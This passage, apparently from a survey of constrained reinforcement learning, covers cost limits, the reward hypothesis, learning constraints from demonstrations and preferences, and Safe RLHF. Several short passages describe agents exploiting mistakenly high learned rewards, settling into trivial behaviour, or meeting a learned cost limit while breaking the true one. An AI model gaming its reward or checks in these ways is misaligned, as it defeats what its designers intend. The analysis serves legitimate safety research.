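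If the learned cost has the same error, the true cost can exceed the limit by at most 1. A designer could therefore guarantee a true cost of at most 25 by setting the limit to 24.

This argument needs a bound on the learned reward's error everywhere the policy might go, which is hard to obtain. People can judge only the behaviour they see. Training then moves the policy towards behaviour with the highest learned reward, including behaviour whose reward is mistakenly high. In the courier's case, the parcels break on the route with the highest learned reward.

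The estimates of r and c may also change from one round to the next if people keep giving judgements during training, so a policy can become infeasible without changing. If new judgements raise the estimated cost of the fast route from 0.2 to 0.25, the courier's quarter mixture has an expected cost of 0.0625, which is over the limit, and the robot has to cut its fast deliveries to 20%. The proof for safe policy iteration compares successive policies under one fixed cost function, so it doesn't apply when that function changes between policies.

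### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues discuss an objection that concerns the cost function as well as the reward. They use "alignment" to mean the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. A constrained agent needs a reward function and usually at least one cost function, so there are more functions to get wrong, and an error in the cost could make the agent unsafe. Critics say that constrained learning "is simply moving the alignment problem around" without solving it.

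The critics' alternative, pursued in much of the research on alignment, was to learn objectives from human data, such as people's comparisons of two behaviours, instead of writing safety specifications by hand. Its proponents expected handwritten specifications to omit some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage it.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with this programme, because a technique that learns rewards from human data can learn costs too. This part of the reply is sound, because cost functions are mathematically the same kind of object as reward functions and can be learned with the same methods. But Ray and colleagues also concede the critics' main point, since the constraint does not define harm.

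The rest of the reply was conjecture, and Ray and colleagues label it as such. They expected that separate constraints would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and would help agents meet those requirements more reliably. They give two arguments:

- An algorithm usually needs less data if it exploits the structure of its problem. Dividing instructions into "do"s, expressed by the reward, and "don't"s, expressed by the costs, is one such structure.
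- "Don't"s should transfer better. A reward for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling something else, whereas a cost for striking a human matters whatever the robot is building.

The Safety Gym experiments tested neither argument, because they involved no human judgements and no transfer between tasks. OpenAI's post announcing the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), lists three open problems, two of which are studying safe transfer learning and combining constrained learning with "implicit specifications (like human preferences)" for rewards and costs.

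The argument about transfer is plausible for the cost function but weaker for the limit. Safety Gym's limit of 25 applies to an episode of 1,000 steps. The same limit would be twice as strict per step in a task that lasts twice as long. A learned cost function can transfer only if the new robot's observations reveal the harm in a similar way. A function that recognises a blow from the force on a robot arm would not work for a robot without a force sensor.

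Lin and Brown (2026) provide some later evidence in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. They consider a crowd of people with different goals who agree about which states and actions are unsafe. The people compare pairs of behaviours without saying whether a choice reflects their goal or their concern for safety. Lin and Brown prove that if the shared aversion to harm is strong enough to outweigh any difference in goals, a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons will rank every safe behaviour above every unsafe one.

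However, the model may also learn the goal of whoever contributes most of the data. In one test, the majority preferred a target speed of 0 to a target speed of 5 and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward separated safe behaviour from unsafe, but it was also too high for whatever the majority favoured. Adding such a reward to a new task's reward therefore adds the majority's goal as well as the safety rule, and Lin and Brown found that the result was very sensitive to how they weighted the two rewards.

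Their own method learns skills from the comparisons and then trains a controller to combine them for a new task. This greatly reduced safety costs, and the agents performed comparably to agents trained with the true safety signal. So prohibitions can transfer to new tasks, and they transfer better without the goals of the old tasks. The experiments assume that the same things are unsafe in every task, which makes transfer easier. The reward for each new task still came from outside.

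### Constraints as an easier way to state a task

Even if constraints only replace one specification problem with another, the new one might be easier. With constraints, as OpenAI put it, "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". The designer of a self-driving car, for example, would choose an acceptable collision rate instead of a penalty for each collision.

Roy and colleagues tested this argument on video game characters in work done at Ubisoft. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. The researchers first tried a single reward that subtracted a fixed penalty for each lapse. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps with every combination.

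| Requirements | Combinations tried | Agents that met every requirement and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The last search took about a billion steps of training and produced nothing usable. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid or an expert's guess might have done better. Still, each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, while a designer who uses constraints only has to write one more limit.

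Indicator costs also make the limits easier to choose. Each cost is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and the limit applies to the share of steps on which it occurs. The designer can then write "at most 1% of steps in lava". With less intuitive costs, researchers sometimes have to train an unconstrained agent first to see what range of values is normal, as Zhang, Vuong and Ross did to set the speed limits for FOCOPS.

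An indicator also avoids a common problem in reward design. A character that gets a bonus for every step it spends looking at the marker may delay reaching the goal to collect more bonuses. If it instead gets a penalty for every step it spends looking away, it may try to end the episode as soon as possible. A limit on the share of steps creates neither incentive, because a share does not accumulate with each step as bonuses and penalties do.

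But a limit on the share of time an agent spends in lava can be misspecified too. An agent that spends 5 of 100 steps in lava breaks a limit of 1%. If it then stands on safe ground for another 400 steps, it meets the limit, though it has spent just as long in the lava. The reward for reaching the goal has to discourage this waiting, so the designer still has to think about how the reward and the constraint interact.

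The constrained agents learned with a Lagrangian method. Each constraint had its own multiplier, and Roy and colleagues rescaled the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward added up to 1. Without this rescaling, a constraint that went unmet for a long time could destroy what the agent had learned. They showed this by imposing an impossible rule, that a character never touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replacing it with a feasible one. The ordinary multiplier kept growing and the agent's performance collapsed, while the rescaled version remained stable.

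The agents solved the navigation task under any one constraint, but with five at once they satisfied all the constraints and failed at the task entirely. They had settled into a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a constraint, so the reward had little influence on what they did.

Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a constraint that the character had to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Agents trained for 10 million steps then met all the requirements and completed the task. Learning was much faster when the multiplier for this success constraint could also raise the weight on the main reward, which the agent receives for getting closer to the goal as well as for reaching it. The same approach worked with four behavioural constraints on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground, although training took up to 50 million steps.

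These experiments are good evidence that constraints spare the designer from choosing weights, but they are less informative about choosing what to measure. A person still wrote the reward for progress, the test for success and the indicator for each behaviour, and Roy and colleagues evaluated the agents with those same functions. The comparison was also uneven, because the agents with five constraints trained for more than three times as many steps as those in the penalty search. The researchers were mainly interested in the final behaviour, so the results do not address harm during training.

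### Could a single reward replace the constraints?

Some researchers would instead do without constraints. Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If that is right, a suitable reward could express any limit on harm, and a separate cost function would be at most a convenience.

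Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that the reward hypothesis does not hold for constrained problems, which it calls "genuinely different" from ordinary MDPs. The courier example shows why. Suppose we could give the two routes any rewards we liked, F for fast and S for slow. If the robot goes fast with probability p, its expected reward is S + p(F − S). This is a straight line in p, so it is either flat or highest at one end. The constrained problem requires a score that peaks when p is a quarter, so no choice of F and S will work.

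A Markovian reward, such as r(s, a), depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that if one such reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal that combines several rewards, then a fixed weighted sum of those rewards can too. A constrained goal ranks infeasible policies by how close they come to the limit and feasible ones by their reward. No weighted sum reproduces this order, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

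Whether a reward can express a task depends on what counts as expressing it. If the reward only has to make a given policy the only optimal one, such a reward exists for every deterministic policy. Skalse and Abate consider this test too weak because algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in complex environments. In their view, the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training produces. Even the weaker test can fail for randomised policies. An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* notes that no Markovian reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

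Other work reaches similar conclusions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) includes constrained problems in a wider class of goals that depend on how the agent divides its time among states and actions, and shows that no reward that stays fixed over time can express this class. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ranking of behaviours or a partial ranking of trajectories, and proves that under each definition some tasks have no Markov reward. One such task is to take different actions in two states, when it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or correctly report that none exists.

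The Lagrangian method can still solve a constrained problem with a changing reward, but Szepesvári warns that the multiplier should adjust faster than the policy. In a test with one state and two actions, where the optimal policy takes each action half the time, the policy converged to one half when the multiplier was faster. When the policy was faster, it kept swinging between always and never taking the first action. Szepesvári found that nearly all the papers on learning in CMDPs that used two speeds made the policy faster, but had not seen a complete proof that making the multiplier faster works.

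*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) asks which goals a reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. A Markov reward, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over when the same experience comes before each history. Constrained goals can violate two of the classic axioms.

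One is independence, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. The courier's operator prefers going fast a quarter of the time to always going fast, because always going fast breaks the limit. Now suppose that road closures force the robot to go slow on three days out of four, whatever its policy. Going fast whenever the roads are open now means going fast in a quarter of all deliveries, which meets the limit exactly and earns 7. Going fast in a quarter of the deliveries on open days means going fast in one delivery out of 16, which earns only 6.25. The operator now prefers to go fast whenever the roads are open, which reverses the original preference and violates independence.

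The other is continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C should be exactly as good as B. The operator ranks the quarter mixture first, always going slow second, and always going fast third. But the quarter mixture already uses the whole limit, so any added chance of always going fast makes the gamble infeasible and therefore worse than always going slow, which means no gamble between the first and third options is exactly as good as the second.

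These violations can be evidence against the hypothesis or against constrained goals. If the operator dislikes scrapes because each one costs the same amount to repair, the reversal is hard to defend, and a fixed price per scrape would describe the goal better. If an insurer or regulator limits the total number of scrapes, the reversal makes sense, because the road closures leave more of the allowance for the remaining days. Ray and colleagues' claim that safety requirements have a saturation point falls between these two cases, since it gives the operator a reason to stop caring about harm below a certain level.

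The dispute matters less when the limit is zero, because a large enough fixed penalty then makes the safe policy optimal in any small, fully known problem where a safe policy exists. For the courier, a penalty of 21 per unit of cost reduces the fast route's value to 5.8, below the slow route's 6, so the best policy is to take the slow route every time, without a coin toss.

Roy and colleagues note that even where a single reward exists, it may be too complex for a person to write. The theorem by Bowling and colleagues comes with an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward from preferences, so a designer would not have to invent the reward values. But the designer would still have to supply consistent preferences.

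## Can the limits be learned from people when the reward is given?

A designer can often state a task more easily than the limits on how to do it. A human driver who has to reach a destination quickly knows not to run red lights or endanger pedestrians, but a learning agent does not. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) therefore has the designer write the reward and the algorithm learn the constraint by observing somebody who already respects it.

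### Learning from what an expert avoids

In their illustration, an agent can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world there is a lion on it. The simulator doesn't include the lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one and earns less reward. The agent can conclude from this sacrifice that it should avoid the lower bridge, without finding out why.

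Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to learn the limits from people's behaviour when the reward is given. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) instead take the reward as known and look for the most likely constraints.

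The method assumes the expert tends to choose well-rewarded behaviour, but not always the best. The probability of a behaviour with total reward R is proportional to e^(βR), where a larger β means the expert follows the reward more closely. A constraint removes some behaviours, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The most likely constraint removes as much probability as possible without removing anything the expert did.

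Suppose β is 0.5 and a human courier can take the fast route for a reward of 10, the slow route for 6 or a long route for 2. The courier takes the slow route on each of ten deliveries.

| Forbidden routes | Predicted chance of going slow on each delivery | Likelihood of ten slow deliveries, relative to no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 1 |
| Long | 12% | 1.2 |
| Fast | 88% | 570 million |
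| Fast and long | 100% | 2 billion |

Forbidding the fast route explains nearly all of the expert's behaviour. Forbidding the long route as well fits even better, because the likelihood is always highest when the constraints rule out everything the expert didn't do. To avoid forbidding too much, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time, starting with the one that improves the likelihood most, and aims to explain the behaviour with as few as possible.

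The calculation also shows why the method needs the expert's reward. If the expert knows that the fast route breaks parcels and values it at 3 instead of 10, the predicted chance of going slow is 74% even without a constraint. Forbidding the fast route then makes the ten deliveries only six times as likely. An algorithm that still used a reward of 10 would treat the deliveries as strong evidence that the fast route is forbidden, when the expert only prefers the slow one.

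The designer doesn't have to write this reward by hand. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from recordings of people crossing an empty space, then detected an obstacle from later recordings of people walking around it. This method requires data from a period when the constraint is known to be absent, which is easy to get for an obstacle in a room but hard for a rule that drivers have always followed.

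An inferred constraint may have nothing to do with safety. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Both appear as constraints, and the recordings alone don't show which one matters for safety.

The method also has trouble with the kind of limit that defines a CMDP, because it can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. With a cost limit of 0.05, the best courier takes the fast route in a quarter of deliveries, and a single fast delivery rules out the hypothesis that the fast route is forbidden. Anwar and colleagues likewise consider only constraints with a limit of zero, arguing that safety constraints are often absolute.

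Their contribution is to replace the list of candidate constraints with a neural network that estimates, for each state and action, whether it is allowed. Training alternates between two steps:

- Train a policy to maximise the known reward while avoiding what the network currently forbids, using a Lagrange multiplier.
- Compare this policy's behaviour with the expert's, and adjust the network to allow more of what the expert does and less of what the policy does.

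An extra term in the training objective encourages the network to forbid as little as possible. The method needs no transition probabilities and can handle continuous states and actions. Anwar and colleagues report that the learned constraints also work for agents with different bodies or rewards.

Other work extends Scobee and Sastry's method. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) adapts it to systems with random outcomes and estimates the expert's tolerance for risk along with the constraint. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximates a continuous system with a table of states and actions, so the method can infer constraints directly from observed human movements.

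### Demonstrations of several tasks, or of unknown ones

The agent learns little about the long route from ten deliveries by the slow route, since the courier had no reason to take the long one. But if the courier later delivers to a house on the long route, the agent learns that this route is allowed. If the courier takes a detour to reach a house near the fast route, the agent has more evidence that the fast route is forbidden. Kim, Swamy and colleagues use demonstrations from different tasks in this way in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023). Each new task can give the expert a reason to go somewhere new, so the expert leaves fewer places unvisited merely for lack of a reason to go there.

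If the rewards are unknown, the agent can't tell what a demonstrator gave up by avoiding something, so it has little basis for inferring a prohibition. It can still work out that certain behaviour is safe. Suppose two demonstrators both stay within the limit, and the agent follows the first one's policy in a share p of episodes and the second one's in the rest. Its expected cost is

p × J_c(π_1) + (1 − p) × J_c(π_2) ≤ d

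This holds whatever the demonstrators were trying to achieve, and the agent doesn't need to know c or d. If one courier always goes slow and another goes fast in 10% of deliveries, the agent can safely go fast in any share of deliveries from 0 to 10%. However, it would never discover that 25% is also within the limit. The approach finds a set of policies known to be safe, but doesn't identify what makes other policies unsafe.

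### Comparisons leave the zero point open

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that expert demonstrations are expensive and sometimes impossible to collect. Comparisons are easier for people to provide, because they only have to pick the safer of two episodes produced by the agent.

Researchers usually turn such answers into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For safety, the score is the total cost C of an episode, and lower is better:

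Pr(a person judges episode 1 safer than episode 2) = 1/(1 + exp(C_1 − C_2))

An algorithm then looks for the cost function that makes people's actual answers most probable.

This works less well for a cost than for a reward, because a cost has to be compared with a limit. If the scores are the courier's expected costs, 0.2 for the fast route and 0 for the slow one, people judge the slow route safer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 0.55. Adding the same amount to both costs doesn't change this probability, so no number of comparisons can distinguish between the rows of this table.

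| Learned cost, fast route | Learned cost, slow route | Chance that people judge slow safer | Share of fast deliveries allowed at d = 0.05 | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | No policy meets the limit | Not applicable |

Lowering both costs by 0.05 lets the robot take the fast route half the time, which incurs twice the cost that the true limit allows. Raising both by 0.05 forbids the fast route.

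Adding a constant to the reward does no such harm. If every delivery earns one extra unit of reward, the expected reward of every policy rises by one and the best policy stays the same. If the extra unit is added at every step instead, this holds only when all episodes have the same length, because otherwise the agent could earn more by taking longer.

### Safety labels supply the zero point

A safety label is a person's yes-or-no judgement that an episode is safe. Li and colleagues treat it as a comparison with an imaginary episode that lies exactly at the limit and has a learned cost of 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

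Pr(a person labels the episode safe) = 1/(1 + exp(Ĉ))

where Ĉ is the learned total cost of the episode. Nobody has to supply d, because the labels already contain it. The constraint becomes simply that the expected learned cost must be at most 0.

For the courier, the correct learned costs are now 0.15 for the fast route and −0.05 for the slow one, and people should label the fast route safe 46.3% of the time. If both costs were too low by 0.05, the model would predict 47.5% instead. The labels can reveal the error, but reliably detecting such a small difference would take several thousand of them.

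The labels don't determine the scale of the costs. If people answer more consistently than the formula assumes, the learned costs will be too large, perhaps twice their proper size. This doesn't matter when the limit is zero, because doubling every cost doesn't change the sign of the average. But enlarging or shrinking only some of the costs can change it.

### Why the average can come out too low

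Suppose the true limit is 20, and nine out of ten episodes have a cost of 15 while the tenth has a cost of 80. The average is 21.5, which is over the limit. Relative to the limit, the costs are −5 and +60. A model that estimates them as −5 and +5 ranks every pair correctly and puts every episode on the right side of the limit. But its estimates average −4, so the policy appears safe.

Li and colleagues argue that this kind of error is common because, in many safety tasks, one violation leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle, for example, is likely to remain in a dangerous position for a while. Most episodes therefore have a modest cost and a few have a very high one, so the cost distribution has a heavy tail. Standard Bradley–Terry models tend to produce roughly symmetric estimates that miss this tail and understate the average cost.

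The training loss helps explain why. For an episode that people label unsafe, the loss pushes the learned cost Ĉ up with a gradient of size 1/(1 + exp(Ĉ)), which is 0.5 when Ĉ is 0 but only 0.007 when Ĉ is 5. Once the model clearly classifies an episode as unsafe, further training does little to teach it how bad the episode was.

Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, adds a dead zone of width δ above the limit. The loss for an unsafe episode becomes

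−log(1/(1 + exp(δ − Ĉ)))

so the model has to push the episode's cost well past δ, instead of just past 0, to make the loss small. With δ at 1, the pull at a learned cost of 5 rises from 0.007 to 0.018. Li and colleagues prove that if training starts from the same estimates, the dead zone gives every unsafe episode a higher learned cost after any number of steps.

They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier right tail. But the proof shows only that the estimated costs of unsafe episodes rise, which would also be true if they all rose by the same amount. It doesn't show that the estimates approach the true costs. It also treats each episode's cost as a separate adjustable number, whereas training a neural network changes the estimates for many episodes together.

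A second addition, the signal-to-noise term, rewards the cost model for spreading out its estimates:

−ζ × (variance of the learned costs)/(entropy of the preference labels)

Here ζ sets the weight of the term, and entropy measures how unpredictable the labels are. The term is included because the policy gets little information about what to change if every episode has nearly the same learned cost. Li and colleagues show that a larger variance raises an upper bound on the size of the policy's updates, although this doesn't guarantee larger updates.

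The cost model first learns from comparisons and labels collected in advance. Then, while the policy trains with a Lagrange multiplier, people label a few of its new episodes. The algorithm uses these labels to update the cost model and to adjust δ until the share of episodes that the model classifies as unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe. This corrects errors about where the limit is, but gives no direct information about how far the worst episodes exceed it.

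Li and colleagues also prove that the whole procedure converges to a locally optimal policy for the learned constraint. The proof assumes the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, the order Szepesvári warned against.

### How well the learned limits worked

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In three of them a walking or running robot had to obey a speed limit, and in the other three a simple robot had to reach goals, push a box or press buttons among obstacles. Each method could use answers to up to 20,000 questions, and each result is an average over five random seeds.

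They compared PbCRL with three other methods. The first was PPO with a multiplier and the true costs, which shows what is possible when the constraint doesn't have to be learned. The second used the standard Bradley–Terry loss with safety labels, adapted from Safe RLHF, a method for language models. The third was RLSF, from *Safety through Feedback in Constrained RL* (Reddy Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024). Each cell below gives the return, then the true cost.

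| Task (true limit) | True costs known | PbCRL | Standard Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,084 / 3.3 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,415 / 3.7 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,247 / 4.9 | 5,948 / 5.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
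| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks. The standard model went over on five, by up to 35%. On Goal and Button, PbCRL's returns were close to those of the agent given the true costs. They were 10–13% lower on the speed-limit tasks and a third lower on Push.

The results on Button show that a cost model can classify episodes fairly well and still lead to a policy that exceeds the true cost limit. The standard model classified episodes as safe or unsafe with 82% accuracy, slightly better than PbCRL's 80%. Its policy satisfied the learned constraint, with an average learned cost of −0.5, but its true cost was 27% over the limit. A team that checked only its cost model's classification accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

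On Goal, RLSF made the opposite error. Its average learned cost was 90 when the true cost was 8, so the agent became far too cautious. RLSF takes the true limit d as known and learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each state from people's feedback. That feedback can cover a whole episode in simple tasks but has to concern single states in more complex ones. Li and colleagues attribute the error to the long episodes on which RLSF received feedback. A label for a whole episode doesn't show which steps were unsafe, so RLSF may have assigned a cost to some harmless steps. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how RLSF performs when people can judge shorter stretches of behaviour.

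Further experiments varied the parts of PbCRL. The next table shows how the dead zone affected the true cost and the distance between the learned and true cost distributions in the Goal task. This is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to change to become the other.

| Width of dead zone δ | True cost on Goal (limit 20) | Return | Distance from the true distribution |
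|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 38.9 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 29.1 |

A dead zone of 1 was the best of the four, and a dead zone of 2 overcorrected. But identifying the best value this way requires the true costs, which a designer who needs to learn the constraint doesn't have. Li and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, training the standard model with a stricter limit, which reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance between return and safety. They raise a similar objection to this remedy, that in practice the limit exists only in people's labels.

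The questions asked during policy training, only 2,000 of the 20,000, also mattered. Without them, the true cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit. The signal-to-noise term mainly affected speed and return. Halfway through training on Goal, the cost was 18.4 with the term and 24.8 without it. By the end, the costs were nearly equal, but the return was 23.4 with the term and 20.7 without it. A weight ten times larger made training unstable.

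The heavy-tail explanation is less convincing for driving. In two simulated highway tasks with a limit of 0.1, PbCRL had costs of 0.07 and 0.08, while the standard model exceeded the limit. But on one of these tasks, driving past a blocked road, the distributions the two methods learned were almost equally far from the true one, at 5.9 and 6.0. At least part of PbCRL's advantage on that task must therefore come from something other than the overall shape of the distribution.

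In the robot and driving experiments, a program rather than a person generated the comparisons and labels, using the true costs. The data for the first stage came from a PPO agent with a multiplier, which also needs a cost function to train, so a project without one would have to find its examples elsewhere. Li and colleagues name the assumption of error-free feedback as a limitation. When they made 10% of the comparisons on Goal wrong, the distance from the true distribution rose from 16.8 to 36.8. With 30% wrong, it was 82.8, slightly worse than for the standard model.

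### Finding a shared limit in a crowd's preferences

PbCRL requires people to judge safety separately from everything else. Lin and Brown instead rely on the crowd's shared dislike of unsafe states, without using safety labels or asking separate questions about safety.

Their theorem that a single reward model ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour requires this dislike to be strong. Suppose each person's own goal contributes between −M and M to their reward at each step. Over an episode of L steps, the total contribution can then differ by at most 2LM between two behaviours. If every unsafe step carries a penalty K greater than 2LM, everybody prefers any safe episode to any unsafe one.

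The paper's experiments don't meet this condition. In the Run task, where a ball must roll at a target speed between two boundaries, the goal is worth up to 1 per step and the simulated people compare 64-step segments, so the condition requires a penalty above 128. The experiments use 10, because larger penalties made it much harder for agents to explore. The good results suggest the method can work with a weaker consensus than the theorem assumes.

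A single reward model also learns the majority's goal because, with unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry model ranks each behaviour by its average rate of winning against all the others. For example, if four-fifths of the comparisons between three safe kinds of answer come from a person who ranks them A, B, C, and the rest come from a person who ranks them C, B, A, the model ranks them A, B, C.

| Answer | Chance of beating each of the others | Total |
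|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 against B, 0.8 against C | 1.6 |
| B | 0.2 against A, 0.8 against C | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 against A, 0.2 against B | 0.4 |

The learned order is exactly the first person's, and the second person's opinion has disappeared. Lin and Brown prove a general version. With n possible behaviours, the model reproduces one group's ranking completely if that group's share of the data exceeds

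(n − 1)/(n + N)

For each pair of behaviours on which people disagree, some number of others fall between the two in the group's ranking. N is the smallest such number. In the example, n is 3 and N is 0, so the threshold is two-thirds. With 100 behaviours and the same N, it would be 99%, so the theorem often applies only to overwhelming majorities. But the condition is only sufficient, so a smaller majority can still distort the reward.

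### Combining skills instead of rewards

To keep the shared dislike and leave out the majority's goal, Lin and Brown learn a separate way of behaving for each kind of goal in the crowd. The method works in three stages:

- A neural network reads a set of 16 comparisons made by the same person and summarises them in four numbers. The algorithm doesn't know what the person's goal was, only that the comparisons belong together.
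- A policy learns to behave as a person with that summary would prefer. Each setting of the four numbers gives a different skill, such as moving in a particular direction without exceeding the speed limit.
- For a new task, a controller chooses a setting in each state, and the corresponding skill chooses the action. The controller maximises only the new task's reward, with a penalty for settings unlike those seen in training.

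If every skill avoids unsafe steps, so does any sequence of them. A robot that has learned to move safely north and safely east can travel safely north-east. Lin and Brown also show that if each skill scores within ε of its best possible score, and the controller uses at most m skills in an episode, the expected number of violations is at most mε/K.

This reasoning works for steps that are always forbidden, but not for a limit on total cost. Lin and Brown give an example with two steps and a limit of 1. One skill incurs a cost of 1 on the first step, and the other incurs it on the second. Each skill is within the limit, but a controller that switches from the first to the second incurs a total of 2. Using the same skill for a whole episode would avoid this, but the controller would lose much of its flexibility. The method therefore isn't yet a general way to learn the cost limit of a CMDP.

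The following averages come from six simulated tasks. Reward is relative to an agent that knows the true safety signal, and cost is relative to an agent that ignores safety.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety signal known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a model learned from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Equal mixture of task reward and crowd reward model | 0.82 | 0.05 |
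| Skills, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The first version of the skill method learns a reward and then a policy, while the second learns the policy directly from the comparisons. Both removed at least 97% of the safety cost on average. In Reach, the hardest task, a ball has to avoid six randomly placed hazards. The first version still had 17% of the cost of an agent that ignored safety on this task, and the second had 7%.

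Asking people about safety alone gave the best results of any method that didn't use the true signal. The skill method is therefore most useful when somebody has already collected comparisons for other purposes, or when people can't separate safety from their other preferences.

The skill method's main advantage over adding rewards together appears when one group supplies ten times as much data as each of the others. Its average reward and cost then changed by less than 0.02. With rewards added together, the reward fell by 0.14 and the safety cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45, averaged over ten different weights.

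Lin and Brown also ran a small language test based on the 80–20 split in the example above. An agent had to choose between two replies about pets, some of which contained harmful text. The new tasks ranked the three kinds of pet in orders that matched neither person's preferences. An agent that pursued only the task reward scored 0.95 and chose a harmful reply 24% of the time. The skill method scored 0.75 and never chose one. A safe agent probably can't score much higher than that, because the task rewards the harmful reply in about a quarter of the pairs.

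As in Li and colleagues' robot tests, a program generated all the preferences, and some of the behaviour in the data came from agents that had trained with the true safety penalty. Wrong answers reduced safety more than task performance. So did having fewer comparisons from each person, because the less dangerous of two unsafe episodes could then look like something the person wanted. Lin and Brown say it remains an open question whether real people's judgements have the structure the method assumes.

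The designer still has to supply the reward for each new task, so a courier robot rewarded for scanning parcels in the depot could learn to scan them safely without delivering them.

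## What happens when both the reward and the cost are learned from people?

Nobody has written a function that computes how helpful or harmful a chatbot's answer is, so developers estimate both from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they learn an objective from those judgements and then train a policy on it.

The approach began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. They trained a neural network, called the reward model, to score the preferred clips higher. The agent trained on these scores while people compared more clips.

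When the policy is a language model, the state is the user's prompt x, and people choose which of two responses to x they prefer. Developers fit the reward model r̂ to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, so that preferred responses score higher.

Ordinary RLHF combines everything people care about into one score. When someone compares two responses to a dangerous request, a detailed answer and a polite refusal, they have to choose which is better overall. The data show which response they chose, but not whether they chose it for helpfulness or safety.

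### Separate models for help and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, ask people about helpfulness and harm separately and treat harm as the cost in a constrained problem. Each round of their method has five steps:

- The current language model writes three to six responses to each prompt, which gives 3 to 15 pairs to compare.
- People label each response safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to child abuse.
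- People rank the responses by helpfulness and, as a separate question, by harmlessness.
- A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
- The language model trains to maximise the learned reward r̂ while keeping the learned cost ĉ within a limit.

In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that explains how ranks higher for helpfulness, while the refusal ranks higher for safety. The labels also mark only the refusal as acceptable.

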